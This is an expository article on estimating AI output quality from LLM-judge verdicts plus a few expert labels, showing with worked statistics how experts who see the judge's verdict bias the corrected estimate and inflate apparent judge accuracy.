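# Contamination of expert labels by exposure to model outputs

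## Estimating quality from many model judgments and a few expert labels

Evaluators of AI systems use expert labels to measure and correct a model's verdicts. An expert label is a qualified person's recorded verdict on a single item, such as whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable or whether a scan shows a tumour. Seeing the model's verdict first can contaminate the label, because the expert may partly repeat that verdict and the evaluator would then be checking the model partly against itself.

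The problem is most serious when a language model judges every item and people judge only a small sample. Suppose a company has 100,000 chatbot answers and wants to know what share of them an expert would pass. At ten minutes an answer, experts would need more than 16,000 hours to read them all. So the company has a second language model, the judge, mark every answer pass or fail, and pays experts to label 400. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the few human labels alone give a noisy estimate, while the judge alone gives a biased one because language models err systematically. Many researchers respond by trying to build a better judge. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) instead accepts that the judge is biased and uses the human labels to measure and remove the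 bias.

### The prediction-powered estimate

Say the judge passes 80% of the 100,000 answers, and the 400 that the company drew at random for its experts come out like this:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 280 | 44 |
| Judge fails | 12 | 64 |

Of these 400 answers, the judge passed 324 and the experts passed 292. The judge passed 32 too many, which is 8% of the 400, so the company subtracts 8 percentage points from the judge's 80% and reports 72%.

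In symbols, let $J_i$ be the judge's mark on answer $i$ (1 for pass, 0 for fail), $Y_i$ the mark an expert would give it, $N$ the number of answers, and $S$ the random sample of $n$ answers that experts label. The prediction-powered estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(Y_i - J_i).$$

The second part, the average expert-minus-judge difference on the labelled sample, is the correction term. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* and extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. As they acknowledge, for a plain average the method is the "difference estimator" of survey statistics.

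Write $\bar Y$ and $\bar J$ for the averages over all $N$ answers. Two lines show that the estimate is right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(Y_i-J_i)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Y_i-J_i) = \bar Y-\bar J$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] = \bar J + (\bar Y-\bar J) = \bar Y$$

The first line requires only that every answer had the same chance of entering the sample. Neither line requires any assumption about the judge. Even if the judge marked every answer as failing, the estimate would still be unbiased, because the correction term would then be the experts' pass rate.

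What a bad judge costs is precision. The judge's average over the 100,000 answers involves no sampling at all, so the only randomness comes from which 400 the company happened to draw:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{Y-J}}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2_{Y-J}$ is the variance of the expert-minus-judge difference from one answer to the next. (If the company regards its 100,000 answers as themselves a sample of some larger stream, a further term $\sigma^2_J/N$ comes in. Here it is negligible.) For pass/fail marks the variance of the difference equals the rate of disagreement minus the square of the average difference. Expert and judge disagree on 56 answers out of 400, a rate of 0.14, and taking away $0.08^2$ leaves about 0.134. The experts' own marks have a variance of $0.73 \times 0.27$, about 0.197. The company would therefore need some 590 expert labels, without the judge, to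 match what it gets from 400 with it.

A judge's errors do no harm if they are constant. For example, a judge that scored every answer exactly one point too high on a ten-point scale would add no variance to the corrected estimate. Errors that vary unpredictably between answers do add variance, and enough of them make the corrected estimate worse than the experts' average alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight $\lambda$ wherever they appear in the formula, and choosing the weight that minimizes the variance. A useless judge gets a weight near zero. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7, which moves the estimate from 72% to 72.3%.

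### Confidence intervals and coverage

The company needs to know how far off its estimate might be. The standard error is the square root of the variance above, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For the company, this gives 72%, plus or minus 3.6 points. The experts' labels alone would give 73%, plus or minus 4.4 points.

The "95%" means that if the company drew a fresh 400 answers many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true share. The proportion that actually do is the method's coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their intervals reach the stated coverage as samples grow, without assuming anything about the model that supplies the predictions. An interval computed from the judge's marks alone has no such guarantee. With 100,000 marks, it would extend a quarter of a percentage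 point on either side of 80%, so if the true share is near 72%, it would nearly always miss it.

Tests on real data support this. Chen and colleagues took comparisons between pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two responses, and had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, judge them as well. In each of 1,000 trials, they treated only a random tenth of the human choices as available. Intervals built from the judge alone should have covered the true win rate 90% of the time. They almost always covered it for one combination of judge and chatbots, where the errors happened to cancel, but never for three others. Intervals from the tuned version of the prediction-powered method covered it close to 90% of the time for every combination.

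The correction is needed even when the judge and experts agree closely. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests run directly on judges' pass/fail marks. With a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect", the tests could find a difference where none existed about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

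### Design-based supervised learning

Social scientists reached the same idea from the side of text analysis. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, wanted to use a language model's labels for thousands of documents as the outcome in a regression. In a simulated case they found that a model with 90% accuracy produced 95% intervals with a coverage of only 40%. Their method, design-based supervised learning, replaces each document's label with

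$$\tilde Y_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - g_i).$$

Here $g_i$ is a prediction of the expert's label based on the model's label and anything else known about the document, $R_i$ is 1 if an expert labels the document and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the researcher sends it to an expert. If the researcher picks 100 of 10,000 documents at random, $\pi_i = 0.01$ for every document. Since $R_i/\pi_i$ averages to 1, the two $g_i$ terms cancel on average and the expert's label remains, however poor the prediction. If $g_i$ is the judge's mark and every document has the same probability $n/N$, averaging over all documents gives exactly the prediction-powered estimate.

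The fuller version learns $g$ from the expert labels, predicting each item with a model fitted to other items. On 500 texts about misinformation, with 100 expert labels, its coverage was 96.2%, compared with 0.6% for the language model alone. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two methods on logistic regressions over four datasets. Design-based supervised learning usually came closer to the answer that complete expert labelling would have given. On one dataset it did worse than the expert labels alone, and the researchers could not identify why.

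### What the guarantee assumes

The evaluator has to select the labelled items at random, with known probabilities. In the table above, experts passed 12 of the 76 answers that the judge failed. If the company had sent its experts only such answers to save money, the correction term would be plus 16 points and the company would report a pass rate of 96%, when the true rate is near 72%. The probabilities may differ between items, and even change as labels come in, as long as the evaluator knows them, keeps them all above zero and weights each label accordingly. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) directs experts toward the items whose human labels are hardest to predict and still obtains valid intervals.

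The judge also must not have learned from the labels used to correct it. If the company reads its experts' 400 verdicts and rewrites the judge's instructions until the disagreements shrink, the correction term will understate the judge's errors on the other 99,600 answers. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments of this kind to p-hacking and recommends tuning the judge on a separate set of items.

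The remaining condition is that experts record the target label, meaning the label whose average the evaluator wants. In the running example, the target is an unexposed label, the verdict an expert would give after reading the answer without having seen the judge's verdict. The proof above holds for any label, so if experts record a different one, the formula's estimate and interval will be for the average of that label instead of the target. Researchers acknowledge this dependence. Egami and colleagues list the accuracy of the expert labels among the limits of their method, and Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues say that they take expert labels to be the truth. But authors mostly have ordinary human error in mind, for which statisticians have separate estimators.

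The company wants to estimate how often experts hold a given opinion, whether or not that opinion is correct. An expert who has seen the judge's verdict might well give a better answer, but that answer may differ from the one the expert would have given alone. Labels from exposed experts are therefore suitable only if the company set out to measure what experts conclude with a model's help.

### Why correlation with the judge is welcome

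None of this requires experts and judge to be statistically independent. Evaluators often ask for "independent" expert labels, and the word invites confusion, because statistical independence would make the judge worthless. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of expert labels that the combined data are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,(1-n/N)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts'. With no correlation, 400 labels are worth 400. In the running example $\rho$ is about 0.62, and with the tuned weight the 400 labels do the work of roughly 650. If $\rho^2$ rose to 0.6 they would do the work of almost a thousand. Arawjo's rule of thumb is to aim for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and to give up on a judge below 0.2.

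The gain from correlation between expert and judge is real only when they agree because both assessed the same answer. For example, both may independently fail a response that invents a court case. But an expert who sees the judge's mark can also agree because of it, and the formula treats both kinds of agreement the same way. Agreement caused by the judge's mark shrinks the correction term, which pulls the estimate toward the judge's own average while narrowing the interval around it.

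### How the model's answer reaches the expert

Exposure occurs when an expert learns a model's answer before settling on a label. Often the labelling interface reveals the answer. It may open with the model's "pass" already ticked, a practice called pre-annotation, or show the model's score in a column beside the text.

In other projects, the expert only approves or corrects the model's output. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that chose this method after testing blind labelling. Two annotators checked a model's labels for 24 emotions and other qualities on 40 Polish texts, then worked without seeing the model's labels. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, and the team went back to correcting the model's labels for the next 160 texts. Two people and 40 texts are weak evidence that blind labelling changes little,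 and other projects may not save time by showing annotators the model's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, suggestions from a language model did not make people faster but did make them more confident. According to the paper, this kind of review will probably become more common.

Exposure can also happen during adjudication, when someone settles a disagreement with the model's answer in view. During the data collection for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the researchers showed people GPT-4's judgment whenever it differed from their own. People called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Because the researchers revisited only the disagreements, any change could only raise agreement with GPT-4, and they did not recheck cases where someone had mistakenly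 agreed with it.

The last route bypasses the evaluator, because the expert privately asks a chatbot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that contractors on projects to improve OpenAI's models, work that includes rating ChatGPT's responses, had lost their jobs for using AI against the rules. Nobody seems to know how common this is among people who assign labels. When Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 44 of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers said they had noticed language-model use. The most common clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously quick work. Multiple-choice labels have no writing style to examine, so detectors of machine-written text are of little use for them, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted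 Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The private chatbot can contaminate the expert's labels even if it isn't the company's judge, as long as the two tend to make the same mistakes.

### Anchoring and deference

An expert who has seen a model's judgment may move toward it for two different reasons. One is anchoring, a pull toward a value one has been shown, whatever its source and even if it carries no information. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) cites experiments in which irrelevant numbers shifted the estimates of language models too. An expert who is inclined to give an answer 5 out of 10, sees that the model gave it 8, and settles on 6 may have been anchored without considering whether the model is a competent judge.

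Deference is adopting an answer because one trusts its source or wants to save effort. The same expert might think the judge has probably checked the citations and enter 8, or might enter 8 without reading the answer. Zhang and colleagues model cheating workers as deferring in this second way. A worker does the task honestly on some questions and copies a "cheap signal", the output of a language model, on the rest.

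On a ten-point scale, anchoring can shift an expert's score partway toward the model's, while trust in the model can lead the expert to copy its score exactly. With pass/fail marks the two look identical, because either one can turn a "fail" into a "pass". To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary what the expert believes about the source, for instance by presenting the same suggestion once as a model's verdict and once as a random draw. Anchoring should still affect the expert's mark when the suggestion is described as random, whereas the effect of trust should disappear.

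## How seeing the judge's answer biases the estimate

The effect on the company's estimate depends on how often experts change their marks to match the judge's, whether from anchoring or deference. The switch rate, $s$, is the share of answers changed this way, out of those on which the expert would have disagreed with the judge without seeing its mark.

Researchers who study AI advice use similar measures. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) recorded each participant's own prediction, showed them the AI's, and reported a "switch percentage". In *Why not both?* (2023), participants who saw only a model's prediction switched to it in 50% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. Participants in three other conditions switched in 34% to 45% of such cases, though the differences were not statistically significant. A switch rate of 0.5 is therefore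 reasonable for an example. It could be too low for pre-annotation, in which experts see the judge's mark first, because these participants had already committed to an answer.

### From the switch rate to the bias

Let $Y_i$ be the unexposed label for answer $i$, as before, and let $Z_i$ be the exposed label. If the expert would have agreed with the judge anyway, assume that seeing the judge's mark changes nothing, so $Z_i = Y_i$. If the expert would have disagreed, $Z_i$ equals the judge's mark $J_i$ with probability $s$ and otherwise stays at $Y_i$. One line covers both cases:

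$$\mathbb{E}[Z_i] = Y_i + s\,(J_i - Y_i).$$

Averaging over all $N$ answers gives the expected mean exposed label, $\bar Y + s(\bar J - \bar Y)$. The earlier proof that the prediction-powered estimate is right on average holds for any label, so with exposed labels the estimate centres on this value. Its bias is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] - \bar Y = s\,(\bar J - \bar Y),$$

which is the switch rate times the judge's own bias. The correction term should remove all of the judge's bias, but it removes only the fraction $1-s$. If experts never switch, the estimate is sound. If they always switch, the company gets the judge's average back.

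The same formula works for scores on a scale. An expert who moves halfway toward the judge's score every time produces the same average as one who copies the score half the time.

A constant switch rate is a simplification. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) found that people switched less when they were confident in their own guess and more when the transcript was hard. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators who liked AI left more of its errors uncorrected, while those who disliked it more often changed labels that were already right. The model above does not allow for changes of this second kind. The formula still holds if the switch rate varies between items and people, as long as the average rate is the same for disagreements in both directions.

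### A worked example

Change the company's numbers slightly. The judge still passes 80% of the 100,000 answers, but unexposed experts would pass 70%, and the company now pays for 500 labels. On 14% of answers only the judge gives a pass, and on 4% only the expert does. With a switch rate of 0.5, a typical sample looks like this:

| | Unexposed experts | Exposed experts |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 330 | 365 |
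| Only the judge passes | 70 | 35 |
| Only the expert passes | 20 | 10 |
| Both fail | 80 | 90 |

With unexposed labels, the judge has passed 50 too many of the 500 answers, so the company subtracts 10 points from 80% and reports 70%. With exposed labels, the excess is only 25, so the company subtracts 5 points and reports 75%.

Exposure also narrows the confidence interval. For unexposed labels, the variance of the expert-minus-judge difference is the 0.18 rate of disagreement minus $0.10^2$, or 0.17. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.17/500}$, about 1.8 points, and the 95% interval is ±3.6 points. Exposure halves the disagreement to 0.09 and the average difference to 0.05, so the variance falls to 0.0875, the standard error to 1.3 points and the interval to ±2.6 points.

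So the company reports 75%, plus or minus 2.6 percentage points, when the true figure is 70%. The true figure is about 3.8 standard errors below the centre of the estimates, but the 95% interval extends only 1.96 standard errors either side of each estimate. The interval therefore contains 70% only when the estimate falls at least 1.8 standard errors below that centre, which happens about 4% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

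Much smaller switch rates also do damage, though at 500 labels a rate of 0.1 costs little:

| Switch rate | Estimate centres on | 95% half-width (points) | Coverage of the true 70% | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 3.6 | 95% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 3.4 | 91% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 72.5% | 3.2 | 66% | 86.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2.6 | 4% | 91% |
| 0.75 | 77.5% | 1.8 | 0% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 80% | 0 | 0% | 100% |

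Down the table, the interval narrows and agreement with the judge rises, so everything the company can observe improves. Only the two columns that require knowing the truth get worse. In the last row, the interval has zero width. Arawjo warns that prediction-powered software treats 100% agreement as perfect, and suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one with a judge error in each direction. That would widen the interval, but it would still centre on 80%.

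The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Chen and colleagues compare with the prediction-powered one, gives the same wrong answer when the labels are exposed. It uses the labelled sample to estimate how often the judge passes good answers and fails bad ones, then solves for the true pass rate. With unexposed labels, those rates are 94.3% and 53.3%, and the formula returns 70%. With exposed labels, they appear to be 97.3% and 72%, and it returns 75%.

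### Less weight on the judge, or more labels

An evaluator who suspects the judge might want to lower its weight $\lambda$. With exposed labels, the weighted estimate is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(Z_i - \lambda J_i).$$

The two $\lambda$ terms cancel on average, so the estimate centres on the mean exposed label whatever the weight. Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the judge from the formula and leaves the plain average of the experts' labels, which also centres on 75%. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes estimation from expert labels alone as valid but wasteful. That is true when the labels are the ones the evaluator wanted, but here seeing the judge's answers has already influenced them. Coverage rises to about 27% at $\lambda = 0$ only because the interval is wider, at 3.8 points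 either side.

Automatic tuning makes the bias slightly worse. Because the experts have copied the judge, the judge looks like a better predictor of experts, so tuning gives it more weight. The weight that minimizes the variance is about 0.62 for the unexposed labels and 0.81 for the exposed ones.

Collecting more exposed labels narrows the interval around the wrong value. With 100 labels, the interval extends 5.8 points either side of the estimate and contains the true 70% about 61% of the time, but with 2,000 it extends only 1.3 points and almost never contains it. The bias stays at 5 points while the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of labels doubles the bias as measured in standard errors.

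Survey statisticians know a version of this as the big data paradox. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same square-root growth for election polls in which willingness to respond is related to how people vote. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that the Delphi-Facebook survey's intervals were very narrow and had almost no chance of containing the official vaccination rate. The intervals from an Axios-Ipsos survey, smaller by at least a factor of ten, contained it in 10 of 11 waves. The arithmetic is the same for the company's estimate, although its bias comes from wrong labels on a properly random sample rather than from who responded.

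The company cannot count on a panel to remove this bias either. Suppose three exposed experts mark each answer, all three would have given the same unexposed label, and the majority decides. If each independently switches to the judge's answer with probability 0.3, the majority switches 22% of the time, so the panel helps somewhat. At 0.5 the panel switches as often as a single expert, and at 0.7 it raises the rate to 78%. Independence is also doubtful, since a verdict that persuades one expert will probably persuade others. If all three always switch together, the panel is no better than one expert. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove a related result for quality control: when reviewers share a persistent bias, a method that assumes they are independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

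Removing the bias requires either labels from experts who have not seen the judge's marks or a separate measurement of how much seeing the marks changed the experts' labels.

### When the judge's errors cancel

If the judge wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails, its average is right and $s(\bar J - \bar Y)$ is zero at any switch rate. Exposure therefore doesn't bias the estimate for the whole collection, and the estimate's interval keeps its coverage.

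Estimates for parts of the collection can be wrong even when the overall estimate is right. Suppose half the answers are long and half are short, and experts would pass 70% of each without seeing the judge's answers. The judge is biased toward long answers and passes 80% of them but 60% of the short ones, so its overall pass rate is also 70%. With a switch rate of 0.5, the company would get the total right but report pass rates of 75% for long answers and 65% for short ones. That ten-point gap is half the judge's own gap, but the company would attribute it to its experts.

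Exposure also makes the judge look more accurate than it is. In the main example, exposure raises the judge's agreement with experts from 82% to 91%, which halves the judge's apparent error rate. The judge passes 47% of the answers that unexposed experts would fail, but only 28% of those that exposed experts fail. A company that uses its expert labels to decide whether the judge is good enough to work unsupervised would be badly misled, regardless of how exposure affects the average.

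The inflated agreement even undermines a worst-case check. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge that agrees with the true labels at rate $r$ can be biased by up to $1-r$ in either direction. From 91% agreement, the company would conclude that its judge is off by at most 9 points, when it is actually off by 10.

Medical researchers have rules against letting a model's output influence the expert labels used to test it. Radiologists' assessments usually serve as the standard for testing AI on scans. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), a review of 16 studies, left one out of its meta-analysis because the AI's output had informed the standard it was tested against. The review called this a "fundamental methodological flaw".

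A reference standard can share a model's errors even when nobody has seen the model's output. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a classifier trained on labels from the same public repository as the X-rays. Measured against the repository's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the classifier's help. A separate panel of three readers, a radiologist and two trainees, found 23 of the images indeterminate. Measured against the panel's labels for the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant. The comparison is rough, because the second result comes from fewer and easier images and the panel's members often disagreed, but it suggests that the choice of standard can account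 for much of a model's apparent benefit.

### When experts follow one verdict more than the other

Experts may not be equally ready to switch in both directions. Baltay and colleagues point out that when a model misses something on a scan, there is no alert to prompt a second look. A false alert gives the reader a spot to check. Something similar could happen with chatbot answers. If the judge mistakenly fails an answer for a supposedly invented citation, the expert can look up the citation, but a mistaken pass gives the expert nothing to investigate.

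Let $a$ be the share of answers that only the judge would pass and $b$ the share that only the unexposed expert would pass. Write $s_{\text{pass}}$ for the switch rate toward a judge's "pass" and $s_{\text{fail}}$ for the rate toward a "fail". The bias is then

$$s_{\text{pass}}\,a - s_{\text{fail}}\,b.$$

When the two rates are equal, this reduces to the earlier formula, since $a-b$ is the judge's bias. When they differ, the estimate can be biased even if the judge is not. Suppose the experts and the judge each pass 70% of answers and disagree on 9% in each direction. If experts follow 60% of the judge's mistaken passes but only 20% of its mistaken fails, the estimate centres on 73.6%. With 500 labels, the interval extends about 2.9 points either side and contains the true 70% about 31% of the time. The company would have done better to publish the judge's uncorrected average, which is unbiased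 in this example.

Unequal switch rates can also reduce the bias or push the estimate away from the judge's figure. In the main example, if experts followed 10% of the mistaken passes and 60% of the mistaken fails, the estimate would centre on 69%, slightly below the truth, even though the judge is too lenient. An evaluator who knows whether the judge is too lenient or too harsh therefore still needs the two switch rates to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

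Seeing the judge's answer will sometimes improve an expert's label, because the answer reflects something real that the expert missed. But people are not always good at telling when to switch. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants with no AI experience who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of disagreements where it was right and 73.3% where it was wrong. Even when the exposed label is better, the company's target is the unexposed one.

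### Comparing two systems

Evaluators often care less about a pass rate than about which of two systems is better. If the judge is too lenient by the same amount for both systems, and the switch rate is also the same, the bias cancels in the difference. If it favours one system, exposure carries part of the favouritism into the comparison. Write $D_Y$ for the true difference in pass rates and $D_J$ for the difference according to the judge. With exposed labels, the estimated difference centres on

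$$(1-s)\,D_Y + s\,D_J.$$

Suppose experts who hadn't seen the judge's answers would put system B ahead by 3 points, while the judge's labels put system A ahead by 7. At a switch rate of 0.3, the two systems appear tied. Above that rate, the company picks the wrong system, and at 0.5 it reports A ahead by 2 points.

Language-model judges can favour particular systems. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three language models judge code patches from 35 publicly released coding agents and compared their verdicts with the results of running the software's tests. The judges accepted failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them. In one comparison, moving from an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a high-effort successor lowered the share of issues solved by 0.4 points according to the tests, but raised it by 9.6 points according to GPT-6 Sol. The study didn't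 involve experts, but if experts who would otherwise have agreed with the tests had switched to GPT-6 Sol's verdict on half their disagreements with it, they would have credited the newer agent with an improvement of 4.6 points.

The favouritism can also penalise the stronger system. Dorner and colleagues consider a yes/no task in which the judge's answers serve as the answer key, and several systems that are each right whenever the judge is right. A more accurate system disagrees with the judge more often, so the judge ranks the systems in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

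In Li's tests on customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalized a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignored. An expert who reads the judge's comment "did not follow procedure" next to a transcript may well start penalizing the habit too. Expert labels are supposed to correct this kind of error, but when experts see the judge's reasons, the correction is weakest where those reasons are most persuasive.

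### How many expert labels a judge can save

Even with perfect labels, a judge can replace only so many experts. Dorner and colleagues proved that for pass/fail marks, no unbiased method that uses just the two sets of marks can make $n$ expert labels worth more than

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is again the correlation between judge and experts. The limit holds however many answers the judge marks. The judge accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of the variation in the experts' marks, and only the experts can supply the rest. The tuned prediction-powered estimate reaches the limit when the judge has marked far more answers than the experts have, so there is no cleverer formula to look for.

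For systems at the frontier, the main result is that a judge can at best double the value of the expert labels. This holds when the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated system passes, because $\rho^2$ is then at most one half. For example, a judge that is right 85% of the time and a system that passes 90% of the time meet the condition. In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, the maximum gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged a much weaker one. Those tests used models from 2024 and earlier, and today's judges may correlate better with experts, but the theorem does not depend on which models are used.

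Exposure inflates $\rho$, which makes the judge appear to save more labels than it does. In the main example, $\rho^2$ is 0.30 for unexposed labels, so the limit on the effective sample size is 1.42 times the number of labels. For exposed labels, $\rho^2$ appears to be 0.56 and the limit 2.29. Using Arawjo's formula, the company would calculate an effective sample size of about 1,140 for its 500 exposed labels, whereas 500 unexposed labels would give about 710. Counting bias as well as random error, the 500 exposed labels are about as accurate as 80 unexposed labels with no judge.

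The evaluator can no longer rely on the factor-of-two result either. Suppose unexposed experts would pass 90% of a system's answers. Only the judge passes 5% of the answers and only the expert passes another 10%, so they agree on 85%. The result's condition holds, and the judge multiplies the value of the labels by at most 1.12, which hardly justifies using it. If exposed experts switch to the judge's answer at a rate of 0.5, agreement appears to be 92.5% and the pass rate 87.5%. The condition then seems to fail, and the apparent limit rises to 1.90.

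Published rules for deciding whether to use a judge depend on the same inflated numbers. The company's judge has a $\rho^2$ of 0.30 with unexposed labels, below Arawjo's threshold of 0.4, but 0.56 with exposed labels. Cohen's kappa rises from 0.53 to 0.74, passing Arawjo's roughly equivalent threshold of 0.61. Arawjo's reporting checklist covers how researchers recruited their human raters and what process the raters followed, but has no specific item on whether the raters saw the judge's scores.

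*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes ranking automatic metrics by the share of human labels they save when comparing systems. That share is roughly the squared correlation between human and automatic score differences. If the people giving the human scores had seen one metric's output, that metric would have an unfair advantage in the ranking. Real savings on comparisons can be small. On a set of web-agent tasks with expert labels, Li found that judges multiplied the value of the labels by 1.64 on average when estimating a single success rate, but only by 1.30 when estimating the difference between two agents.

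The error can make later studies too small. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many expert labels a study needs, which depends on how well the judge predicts the experts. Suppose the company runs a pilot with exposed experts and wants an interval of 3 points either side. Using the pilot's figures, it would calculate that it needs about 350 labels, but with unexposed labels it would need about 630. If it then collects 350 labels from experts who haven't seen the judge's answers, its interval will be 4 points either side.

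*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends sending more human reviewers to the kinds of items where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. This could backfire if the experts in the pilot saw the judge's answers. People in the lie-detection experiment switched to the model's answer more often on hard cases. If experts do the same, hard items will show inflated agreement with the judge, and the company will send its reviewers elsewhere.

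## Trained linguists correcting a parser's output

Linguists who build annotated collections of text often have people correct a program's output instead of annotating unmarked text. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) reports a test of this practice from the start of the Penn Treebank project, which labelled over 4.5 million words of American English. The test covered part-of-speech tagging, in which an annotator marks each word as, for example, a singular noun or a past-tense verb. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four texts by hand, then corrected four that a program had already tagged.

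Correcting automatic tags was faster than tagging by hand, more consistent and apparently more accurate. It took 20 minutes per 1,000 words instead of 44, so 4.5 million words would take 1,500 hours instead of 3,300. Annotators disagreed with one another on 4.1% of words when correcting and 7.2% when tagging by hand, and their error rates against a benchmark were 4.0% and 5.4% respectively. Projects for German, French, Arabic and other languages adopted the same approach.

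Correcting a parser's output still saves a lot of time. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) found that annotating the grammar of Czech sentences from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting a parser's output. They estimated that this and other aids would save about 2,000 hours on a project of two million words.

The Penn Treebank test is weaker evidence about accuracy than about speed. Every annotator tagged by hand before correcting the program's tags, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers also built the benchmark by converting the tags of an older collection, the Brown Corpus, and correcting them by hand. The tagging program had learned from the same corpus. If it learned questionable tagging there, the benchmark might have counted that tagging as correct.

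Agreement between annotators can also rise without their work improving, because two people who overlook the same mistake in the parser's output will agree with each other.

### One set of sentences, three standards

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested directly whether correcting a program's output biases annotators toward it. Their annotators produced tags and dependency parses, which show how the words of a sentence depend on each other. Each word has a label for its grammatical relation and points to another word, its head, except the main word of the sentence, which has no head. In "you need help", both "you" and "help" point to "need", with "you" as its subject and "help" as its object. A parser is a program that produces dependency parses, and its labelled attachment score is the percentage of words for which it gets both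 the head and the relation right.

The annotators were five MIT students majoring or minoring in linguistics. They had trained for two months and then spent five months annotating and reviewing essays by learners of English. The experiment used 360 sentences from the same collection of essays. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned four of the students to these tasks:

- One annotated the sentence from scratch, and another reviewed that annotation.
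- A third reviewed the output of a program called the Turbo parser.
- The fourth reviewed the output of a different program, the RBG parser.

Reviewers corrected any annotation they disagreed with. The researchers did not tell them whether a person or a program had produced it. To approve each word's annotation, reviewers had to delete a mark beside the word, so they couldn't approve a sentence by doing nothing.

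This produced three "gold standards", sets of labels that researchers treat as correct when they score a parser. Berzak and colleagues scored both parsers against all three:

| Standard | Turbo's labelled attachment score | RBG's labelled attachment score |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed human annotation | 82.29% | 82.05% |
| Reviewed Turbo output | 89.16% | 84.86% |
| Reviewed RBG output | 84.42% | 87.87% |

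The parsers are practically tied when scored against the human-based standard. Turbo gains almost 7 points when scored against the standard that reviewers made from its own output, and 38.8% of its apparent errors disappear. RBG gains almost 6 points on its own standard, and 32.4% of its apparent errors disappear. Each program's error rate on part-of-speech tags falls by about 49%. A researcher who had only the Turbo-based standard would report that Turbo beats RBG by more than 4 points.

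These error reductions can be read as switch rates, because in the earlier model exposure lowers the rate of disagreement between expert and judge by the fraction $s$. If the human-based standard is taken as what the reviewers would have written unaided, $s$ is about 0.39 for Turbo's parses, 0.32 for RBG's and 0.49 for tags. The rate for tags is close to the 0.5 in the company's example, although these annotators were trained and had been doing this work for months.

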